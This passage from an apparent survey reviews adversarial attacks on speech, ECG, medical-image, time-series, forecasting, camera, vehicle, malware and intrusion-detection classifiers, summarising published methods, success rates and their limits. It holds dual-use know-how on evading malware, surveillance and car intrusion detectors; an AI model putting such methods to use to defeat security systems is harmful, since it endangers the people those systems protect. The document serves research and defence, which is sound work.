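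None of the attackers in this comparison used the defended model's gradients, so the low error rates in the adversarial-training column don't show robustness to a white-box attack. Adversarial training covers small changes to the sound wave, so it also doesn't cover the altered-feature attack, whose budget limits changes to the features rather than to the sound. A tester using that attack would therefore need listeners to confirm that the new audio still contains the original words.

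### Heart traces and the need for a smooth perturbation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. A standard sign attack pushes neighbouring values up and down by the maximum allowed amount, which adds small square steps that a heart would not produce. A norm doesn't penalise these steps for being jagged, but a cardiologist would recognise them as an artefact.

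Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, smoothed the perturbation as part of the attack, passing it through several bell-shaped filters of different widths and optimising the smoothed result. A simpler filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, would cancel a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts, because −2.5 + 5 − 2.5 = 0, but would leave a long stretch of +10 unchanged. The attacker can still use slow shifts, which look more like the ordinary drift in a recording.

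The attack targeted a convolutional network that sorts single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. It changed the network's answer on 74% of the test traces that the network had first classified correctly. Two clinicians, one a heart rhythm specialist, judged almost all of the altered traces to show the same class as the originals, though two readers are few for such a judgement.

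The smoothing also makes the test more realistic. A simple filter or an alert technician might catch an attack that makes the trace jagged, but neither is likely to catch a slow drift.

### Medical scans and the motive for altering them

Attacks on medical images need few new techniques, because the networks are usually convolutional image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. A white-box PGD attack reduced the accuracy of all three to zero.

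The paper's more original contribution is its argument about who would make such attacks. Large sums depend on diagnoses, and an insurer might require an algorithm to confirm a finding before paying for treatment. A doctor who earns money from each operation would then have a reason to alter a picture of a harmless mole until the algorithm classified it as cancer. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some providers already make dishonest claims by exaggerating diagnoses in their billing codes. A company testing a drug could similarly gain from altering the images used to judge whether the drug worked.

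One objection is that someone who can alter a scan can often alter the record too. They could submit another patient's scan, change the billing code or rewrite the report, all without a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection to attacks that subtly alter a stop sign.

The objection is strongest inside a hospital, where staff with access to the image archive usually have other ways to cheat. It is weaker when the person who benefits supplies the picture but has no access to the insurer's records. An altered picture of the patient's own skin would also pass an identity check that a picture of someone else's skin might fail. But the fraud would fail if a doctor reviewed the picture, because the mole would look harmless. The attack therefore makes most sense where an algorithm decides alone and people only check the file later, if at all. A digital signature added by the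 scanner would protect against both alteration and substitution after the scan, whereas a more robust network would protect only against alteration.

### Classifying time series

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, tested a much wider range of signals, the 85 datasets of the UCR archive. They attacked a ResNet with nine convolutional layers whose filters slide along time instead of across an image. They let each value change by up to 0.1. Most series in the archive are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so this is about a tenth of their normal variation.

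FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the basic iterative method by 56.89%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but one of its examples suggests percentage points. On spectra of pure and adulterated beef, the two attacks cut accuracy by 56.7% and 66.7%, which match 17 and 20 of the 30 test samples.

Short series were harder to attack. Each record of electricity demand in Italy has only 24 values, and the example in the paper needed a change of at least 0.3 per value. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that small changes add up over many inputs. Three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated, and they may have resisted attack because their designers made the classes clearly different.

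Perturbations made using only the ResNet also transferred to a second convolutional network, which lost 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under the iterative method. Any wrong label counted as a success and each series had a single label, and both conditions make transfer easier than in speech recognition.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a fraudster could alter spectra to pass off cheap Robusta coffee as Arabica, or alter engine recordings to hide a fault. But a fraudster who controls the measurement file could usually submit a reading from real Arabica instead, so the objection to the scan examples applies here too. The results are stronger evidence of the networks' sensitivity to small changes than of food inspectors facing this kind of fraud.

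### Attacking a forecast

A forecasting model predicts values instead of choosing a label, so the attacker tries to move the prediction by a chosen amount or in a chosen direction. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked recurrent networks that predict a probability distribution for each future step. The network draws a random value from the first distribution and feeds it back as input for the next step. It generates many such sequences to estimate a quantity such as the average price next week.

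The random draws seem to block the gradient, because a draw is not an ordinary function of the input. One solution is to separate the randomness from the network's output:

y = μ + σ · ξ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts, and ξ is a random number drawn in advance. Suppose μ is 0.9 times the last observation, σ is 2 and ξ is 0.5. An observation of 100 gives y = 91, and an observation of 101 gives y = 91.9. With ξ fixed, the slope is 0.9, and the attacker can backpropagate through every later step in the same way. The attacker then averages the slopes over many sets of draws to find how to change the past values to move the expected forecast.

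Dang-Nhu and colleagues showed that small changes to past data could distort a neural network's forecasts for stock trading and electricity consumption. But the attacker must be able to alter the past data the network receives. Someone might alter electricity data by tampering with a few meters. For share prices, which anyone can check against another source, the attacker would have to break into the data feed or pay to move the market.

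### Signals with a phase

Radio receivers, radar and magnetic resonance (MR) scanners often record each measurement as a complex number, with a magnitude and an angle called the phase. People usually look at an image of the magnitude alone. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, therefore designed an attack that leaves every magnitude unchanged. If a measurement has magnitude r and may move by at most ε, its phase may turn by up to

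2 · arcsin(ε / 2r)

With ε = 0.1, an attack can change the phase of a measurement of magnitude 1 by at most 5.7 degrees, one of magnitude 0.1 by up to 60 degrees, and one of magnitude 0.05 or less by any angle. The largest phase changes are therefore possible in the weak parts of the signal, where the phase is already noisy.

Eilers and colleagues report that phase attacks did more damage than ordinary attacks with the same ε, both on networks that compute with complex numbers and on conventional ones. An ordinary attack can change both phase and magnitude, so it can make any change that a phase attack can. If the phase attack still does more damage, the ordinary attack failed to find the strongest perturbation. The result shows that phase is a useful direction to search and that the networks are more vulnerable than the ordinary attacks in the comparison indicate.

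For radio signals, the natural measure of a perturbation's size is its transmission power. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a convolutional network that identifies how a signal was modulated. Their perturbations caused far more errors than conventional jamming of the same power. Using less power makes an attacker cheaper to equip and harder to locate, so small perturbations are useful here even though they don't need to be imperceptible to people.

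### Results by type of signal

The last column mixes several measures, so the rows can't be ranked by it. The attacker had the network's weights in every row except the one on fine-tuned recognisers.

| Domain | Network type | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, DeepSpeech | LSTM | Smallest found, −31 dB on average | Exact sentence: 100% |
| Speech, Kaldi | Neural network with hidden Markov model | Hearing thresholds, relaxed by 40 dB | Exact sentence: 98% |
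| Speech, Lingvo, from a file | Convolutional and LSTM | Penalty for noise above the masking threshold | Exact sentence: 100% |
| Speech, Lingvo, simulated rooms | Convolutional and LSTM | Louder noise with masking penalty | Exact sentence: about 50% |
| Speech, fine-tuned public models | Mostly Transformers | Noise at least 27 dB below the speech | Word error rate: 16.4% → 92.6% |
| Heart traces | Convolutional | Small, smoothed change | Wrong class: 74% |
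| Retina, chest and skin images | Convolutional | Small change to each pixel | Accuracy: 0% |
| 85 time-series datasets | Convolutional | 0.1 per value | Accuracy: down 56.89 points on average |
| Share prices and electricity use | Recurrent | Small change to past values | Shifted forecast, no single success rate |

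## Printed objects, road signs and other attacks through a camera

An attacker who targets a network through a camera has to change an object in front of the lens. The printer, the light, the distance and the camera's software all affect the pixel values that reach the network, and any of them can wipe out a small perturbation.

### From file to paper to photograph

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much error printing and scanning add to an attack on face recognition. When they edited face photographs digitally, changing the face's pixels by an average of 1.7 brightness levels fooled the network every time. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times the size of that change.

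Distance also removes fine detail. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 0.03 and lowers its neighbour by 0.03, a camera twice as far away merges the two into one pixel and the changes cancel out. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that a camera may not register a very faint change, and that someone who alters a road sign cannot control the background.

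Some perturbations still work through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception-v3. Each row below covers 102 randomly chosen pictures, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 brightness levels. The last column, which they call the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly once photographed.

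| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The network classified 71% to 80% of the photographs of unaltered pictures correctly, so the last attack did little damage when its images were printed and photographed, although it was by far the strongest on digital files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. In separate tests on digital files, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks no longer fooled the network after blur, noise or JPEG compression. Changes in brightness and contrast had this effect on fewer than 20%.

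Even examples that fooled the network with high confidence as digital files could fail once photographed. When the researchers selected only examples that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, 87.5% of those aimed at the least likely class no longer fooled it after being photographed. They took all the photographs indoors and from almost straight ahead, so the experiment provides little evidence about other angles.

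### Averaging the loss over many views

If an attacker knows roughly how the image will change on its way to the network, the attack can allow for those changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let g be a random distortion, such as a rotation, a change of light or some camera noise, and let t be the target label. The attacker solves:

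minimise over z: the average over g of [L(g(x + z), t) + λ · d(g(x + z), g(x))]

The first term is the loss for the target label after the distortion. The second term, weighted by λ, measures how different the altered object looks from the original under the same distortion, using a colour scale designed to match human vision. The attacker can't average over every possible distortion, so each step uses a new random sample of distortions and follows the average gradient over that sample.

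A made-up object with three printed patches shows why averaging helps. The attacker can change the brightness of each patch by up to 0.1, and the network recognises the object if its score is positive. The score depends on the camera's position:

front view: 0.1 + z₁ + 3z₂ − 2z₃

side view: 0.1 + z₁ − 2z₂ + 3z₃

| Attack | Change to the patches | Front score | Side score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
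| Optimised for the front view | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimised for the side view | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Optimised for the average | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The average slopes are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the attacker lowers all three patches and fools the network from both positions. This takes changes of just over 0.05, compared with just over 0.017 to fool it from one position. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of distortions generally required a larger perturbation.

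They first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each under 1,000 random distortions, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, the distortion g includes drawing the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient can pass through the drawing step. The average success rate was 83.4% across 10 computer-modelled objects with 20 random target labels each.

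They also 3D-printed an adversarial turtle and an adversarial baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and gave it another wrong label in 31%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the viewpoints alone did not cause the errors. The attack used the network's weights. Two objects are too few to show how often the method works on others.

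### Faces and people

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on paper and attached them to the front of eyeglass frames, for about 22 cents a pair. They optimised each pattern over many photographs of the wearer:

minimise over z: Σₓ L(x + z, t) + κ₁ · TV(z) + κ₂ · NPS(z)

The total variation, TV, is large when neighbouring pixels have sharp differences that a camera might not capture. The non-printability score, NPS, is large when the pattern contains colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms.

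Three of the researchers wore the frames and tried to avoid recognition (dodging) or to pass for a randomly chosen person (impersonation). They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold.

| Wearer | People known to the network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
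|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C, larger frames | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier, as expected for an untargeted attack, but with normal-sized frames wearer C failed to dodge the smaller network in any photograph. He was the only person available for its training who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. The percentages come from 30 to 50 photographs per session. Each wearer kept a neutral expression at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, so the results apply better to an indoor checkpoint than to a street camera.

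Make-up can also prevent recognition. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a two-camera system identified participants in 47.57% of frames when they wore no make-up, 33.73% when they wore random natural-looking make-up, and 1.22% when they wore the adversarial make-up. Wearing any make-up could therefore account for about 14 of the 46 percentage points lost.

A surveillance system may only need to notice that someone is there. Its detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box an "objectness" score, for whether it contains anything, as well as class scores. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a patch about 40 cm wide for a person to hold, using random rotations, sizes, noise and lighting. Their target was YOLOv2, a convolutional detector:

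| Patch on each person | Share of people detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower both scores | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

These figures come from patches pasted digitally into photographs. The score on the clean photographs is 100% only because the researchers used the detector's own output on them as the correct answer. For the printed patch, they provide video footage and say it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right place. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

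A patch can hide a person from a detector without covering them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one that can sit anywhere in the image and make a detector miss every object. It reduced YOLO's mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Early researchers disagreed about whether such attacks could work on a moving car. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one group's argument that the constantly changing view would protect object detectors.

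Eykholt and colleagues tested this on sign classifiers. They restricted the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign and optimised it over real photographs as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the driving test, they filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the altered sign as one chosen speed limit and recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

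| Network | Alteration | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.67% | not reported |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | 80% | 87.5% |

The attack worked despite the moving camera. But the researchers had built both networks and had their weights, and LISA-CNN has only three convolutional layers. They also cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With partly random cropping, the art stickers' targeted success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although 90% and 100% of the answers, respectively, were still wrong.

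The graffiti stickers failed mostly at close range. They did not produce the target label at four of the five positions 5 feet from the sign, but they succeeded at all positions 15 feet or more away. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case a few failures would not matter.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which are meant to hide a sign from a detector. RP₂ is Eykholt and colleagues' method, extended to detectors. Because the cars' software is secret, they developed each attack using two substitute networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs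 (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign.

Of these, 28 failed in all three attempts and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, one with RP₂ and one with SIB. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here, which suggests that success on one car is weak evidence about another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistently fooling a commercial system.

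Wang and colleagues think one major cause is the way cars store signs. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to fool the detector only once. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate on stretch j of the road, and each stretch is long enough for the car to store a sign, their formulas amount to:

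hiding a sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% on each, the first formula gives 3.1% and the second 96.9%. Both formulas treat the stretches as independent. In practice the print, the light and the network stay the same throughout the approach, so successes probably cluster, and the real gap between the two rates should be smaller.

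They then recalculated the three hiding attacks for an attacker who has the network's weights, using printed stop signs photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres:

| Attack | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Average over all distances | Estimated success if the car stores signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ always worked at 25 to 30 metres and was weakest at 5 to 10. A majority vote would mask the close-range failures, but they could determine whether a hiding attack succeeds. A report on such an attack should therefore give the success rate at each distance as well as the average.

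But storing signs can't fully explain the failures. All six attacks on the one car that did not store signs failed, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. The attacks' poor transfer from the substitute models to the cars' unknown networks probably mattered at least as much.

The tests have other limits. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three trials one time in eight, so a single 0-out-of-3 result is weak evidence, though 28 such results together are much stronger. The cars drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine on the roof of a car park. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also measured only whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, who could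 still see the real sign.

False signs may be the greater risk, but the researchers did not test them on the cars. On six research networks, they estimate that SIB's method for creating a false stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time against a system with memory, compared with 12.4% for its method of hiding a real one.

### Other sensors and the rest of the vehicle

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews attacks on many other parts of a vehicle's vision. Researchers have misled sign classifiers with reflected sunlight and shadows, lane detection with marks that look like dirt on the road, and laser-based distance sensors (LiDAR) with 3D-printed shapes. Combining a camera with LiDAR doesn't guarantee safety, since one attack creates false objects that are consistent with both.

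They conclude that sensor inputs are a vehicle's most exposed part in practice, because patches, printed signs and lights are cheap and need no access to its software. Such attacks are cheap to attempt, but the 28 failures on commercial cars show that they may well not work, and designing the patch usually requires a substitute network similar to the target.

They propose testing attacks in a simulation where the car reacts to what it detects, whereas most of the experiments above measure only the network's output. The tests would report collisions, emergency braking and lane departures, along with the attacker's knowledge, the number of trials and the results in different weather. A missed sign in one frame may not change how the car drives, while a brief false obstacle may make it brake.

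False obstacles are the concern in recent work on stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The nearer an object is, the further its position shifts between the two images:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.2 metres apart, a shift of 20 pixels between the two images means the object is 10 metres away. On a striped surface, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. If that error raises the measured shift to 25 pixels, the estimated distance falls to 8 metres.

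The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities tested this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of it close enough to trigger a response such as braking. Both conventional algorithms and neural networks made the error, on several sensors. The September announcement shows that the error can happen but gives no success rates.

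Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same mistake without an attacker, so it is a safety problem as well as a security one. The team's defences therefore target the matching. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. A tester can start with striped objects that vehicles already encounter, before optimising an attack.

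### Aerial and satellite images

Size is the main obstacle to attacks on images taken from far above. If each pixel of a satellite image covers 30 cm of ground, a 40 cm patch like the one for hiding a person is less than two pixels wide, too small to hold a detailed pattern. An attacker would have to cover a roof or a whole vehicle, or alter the image file after the satellite has sent it. The camera's angle varies less than it does from a moving car, but haze, season and the sun's position still change the colours, so a test needs images from several dates.

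Waseda University's running list of papers on adversarial attacks includes three on these images for August 2026 alone: a black-box physical attack on object detection called ColorFD, a training method for robust aerial detectors called ARMOR, and a study of networks that detect changes between satellite images. Change detection gives an attacker two images to target, so researchers should state whether the attacker in their test could alter the earlier image, the later one or both.

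## Programs, network traffic and transactions that must still work

Almost any grid of pixel values is a valid picture, but a program, network connection or payment must still work after an attacker alters it. The attacker gains nothing from a malicious program that crashes or a payment that the bank can't process.

### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or network flows, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, φ(z) = x. Reversing this mapping is often impossible, because an arbitrary list of numbers may not describe any working program. The mapping often has no gradient either, so backpropagation cannot continue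 from the features to the object.

A made-up traffic record shows the problem. A detector receives the number of packets, the total bytes and the average bytes per packet, divided by 1,000, 100,000 and 1,500 respectively. Its suspicion score has slopes of −1, +1 and −1 for the three scaled values. FGSM with ε = 0.02 gives the second row below:

| Traffic | Packets | Bytes | Bytes per packet | Change in score |
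|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 2,040 | 60 | |
| After FGSM | 54 | 40 | 90 | −0.06 |
| With 20 more packets of 60 bytes | 54 | 3,240 | 60 | −0.008 |

The FGSM record is impossible because 54 packets can't add up to only 40 bytes. Someone could send the traffic in the last row, but the extra packets also add bytes, which push the score back up. This feasible change lowers the score only 13% as much as the impossible one.

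Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, written η. If the attacker computes a change δ, the real object has features x + δ + η. In the example, η is +3,200 bytes and −30 bytes per packet. Side effects can help or hurt an attack, but if δ already produces the most confident misclassification possible in feature space, η can't increase that confidence.

They list four constraints that any such attack should state:

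- which changes the attacker can make
- what the object must still do, and which tests confirm it
- whether the object would look normal to a person inspecting it
- which routine processing, such as removing unused code, it must survive

They also prove that if no change allowed by the constraints on the features fools a detector, no real object built within those constraints will either. But a feature-space attack can succeed even when no real object can produce those features, so it proves little until someone builds the object.

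Pierazzi and colleagues made adversarial Android apps by adding working code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The modified apps evaded DREBIN, a linear malware detector, and a hardened version of it. Each took a few minutes on average to make. The researchers consider a limit on the size of the perturbation less relevant for programs than for images.

### Malware detectors that read bytes

MalConv is a convolutional network that classifies a program from its raw bytes, without running it. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes it as the baseline for most attacks on such detectors. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv reads up to 2 MB of a program, applies 128 filters to non-overlapping 500-byte windows, and then uses max pooling.

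In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) attacked their own copy of MalConv by adding bytes that the malicious programs never use. A byte has only 256 possible values, so they used the gradient to choose among the bytes' embeddings, much as the earlier text attack chose among words. With 10,000 bytes chosen this way, 60% of the files evaded the network, while random bytes had little effect.

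They describe the change as less than 1% of the network's input, which is always a million bytes long, with zeros filling the rest when a file is shorter. For a 100,000-byte program, 1% of the input equals a tenth of the original file.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledge that their copy was probably easier to fool than the original MalConv, because they trained it on fewer files and halved the input length. But they changed only a part of the file where the gradient was weak. They also note that simply inspecting the file's structure can reveal unused data, so the attack might not survive routine processing.

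### Malware detectors that read sequences of calls

Other detectors run the program in an isolated environment and record its calls to the operating system, such as requests to open or read a file. A recurrent network can then classify the sequence of calls. Because removing a call may break the program, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) assume in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* that an attacker can only add irrelevant calls or replace calls with others that do a similar job.

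Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, trained one recurrent network to propose extra calls and another to imitate the detector. They attacked six LSTM variants, but had only 180 programs, which left about 36 for testing. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attack was 88% effective against an LSTM. But the attack outputs only a list of calls, and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that an added call might end the program halfway through.

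Rosenberg and colleagues built working programs. They trained a GRU as a substitute, expanding 70 samples to 2,240 much as Papernot and colleagues had done with images. They then attacked many types of detector, including these:

| Detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 100% |
| GRU | 100% |
| LSTM | 99.99% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 93.48% |
| Convolutional network | 100% |
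| Fully connected network | 95.66% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 99.44% |
| Linear support vector machine | 70.90% |

All 18,000 modified programs still made their original calls in the same order and with the same results. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the success to transfer from the GRU, including to the convolutional network. But their algorithm kept adding calls until the target accepted the sequence, so the success rates combine transfer with repeated queries. They don't show how often an example made only on the GRU would fool a convolutional network at the first attempt. The GRU substitute clearly helped, since random changes fooled the fully connected network only 50.29% of the time.

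Pierazzi and colleagues object that the added calls have no effect, so an analysis of the running program could remove them. They also say the modified programs contain traces that simple checks can find.

Zhan and colleagues' defence looks for groups of calls that serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file, and discards unrelated calls before a transformer classifies the rest. They report that it outperformed the other methods they compared. A test of this defence should include an attacker who knows how it works and adds complete groups of harmless calls instead of isolated ones.

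### Intrusion detectors in cars

The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in encryption or authentication. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked six detectors that look for abnormal message contents. Four use LSTM or GRU layers to predict the next message from the previous 39, and raise an alarm if the real one differs too much. Another, CANdito, is an LSTM autoencoder that compresses a window of 40 messages and tries to reconstruct it. These five detectors use recurrence to process sequences of messages, unlike the LSTM in the earlier traffic comparison, which received a single time step.

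The attacker could change only the injected messages, and every value had to stay within its valid range. The table shows the share of malicious messages detected before the white-box attacks and under the most effective of three gradient methods, on traffic recorded from a real car with simulated intrusions added:

| Intrusion | Short LSTM | Short GRU | Long LSTM | Long GRU | CANdito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
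| Random values | 89% → 29% | 90% → 35% | 84% → 24% | 91% → 31% | 98% → 89% |
| One signal changed gradually | 63% → 17% | 62% → 14% | 63% → 12% | 62% → 17% | 78% → 65% |
| One signal lowered to zero | 53% → 18% | 52% → 19% | 56% → 15% | 51% → 19% | 78% → 72% |
| Old messages replace new ones | 27% → 9% | 21% → 8% | 26% → 7% | 22% → 8% | 36% → 12% |
| Old messages added | 66% → 21% | 69% → 22% | 54% → 16% | 69% → 22% | 42% → 29% |

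The choice between LSTM and GRU made little difference. The long GRU kept a slightly higher detection rate than the long LSTM throughout, but neither short version was consistently better than the other.

The last column shows CANdito as much more robust than the other detectors, but it overstates CANdito's robustness because the white-box attack on it was weak. For four of the five intrusions, messages altered to fool one of the other detectors evaded CANdito more often than messages altered to fool CANdito itself. When the intruder added old messages, for example, the transferred attack lowered CANdito's detection rate to 21%, while the white-box attack lowered it to 29%. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred messages too.

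Attackers with less knowledge usually did worse. Against the short LSTM, an attack using a substitute trained on separate data lowered detection of the gradually changed signal to 46%, while the white-box attack lowered it to 17%. Some altered messages became easier to detect, and Longari and colleagues suggest that a perturbation based on poor knowledge can make an intrusion easier to notice. Part of this effect may come from differences between test runs, because in one case detection by the four predictors rose by 12 to 17 percentage points even though the average perturbation rounded to 0.00.

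The attack on the gradually changed signal often altered the messages so much that they resembled normal traffic, so the detector missed them, but they no longer had the effect the intruder wanted. Judged by detection rate alone, these attacks would count as successful.

### Does a deeper detector help?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, compared fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers, using traffic records with 78 features and MNIST digits with 784 pixels. Under FGSM, the results were:

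| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.06 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.1 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 28.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all traffic, ε = 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on digits, ε = 0.1 | 35.3% | 42.5% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 45.1% |

The deepest detector missed all malicious traffic at ε = 0.1 but still had 80% accuracy, because about 80% of the records were harmless. Reports on detectors should therefore give the share of attacks detected as well as the accuracy.

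Extra layers didn't improve detection on unaltered traffic, so the experiment gives some reason to prefer a shallow network for this kind of data. But the deeper networks also had wider layers, so depth may not be the only cause. The two datasets use different scales, so an ε of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for both.

The attack included no check that the altered records could exist. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that feature-space tests cover real attacks, because every real attack eventually changes the features. Pierazzi and colleagues' proof supports this for a detector that passes a complete test, but it doesn't show that the failures in the table correspond to traffic anyone could send.

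### Payments and credit

Payment-fraud models usually combine details of a transaction with figures calculated from the cardholder's history. If a card's average payment is $40 and a thief wants to spend $400, the model receives the amount, the average and their ratio of 10. An unconstrained attack might lower the ratio to 2 and leave the other two values unchanged, but no payment could produce that record. A real payment with a ratio of 2 would be for $80, and the thief would need five of them to spend $400. The model might then flag the number of payments as suspicious. Fields in a credit application are linked in a similar way, since the monthly instalment follows from the loan's size, interest rate and length.

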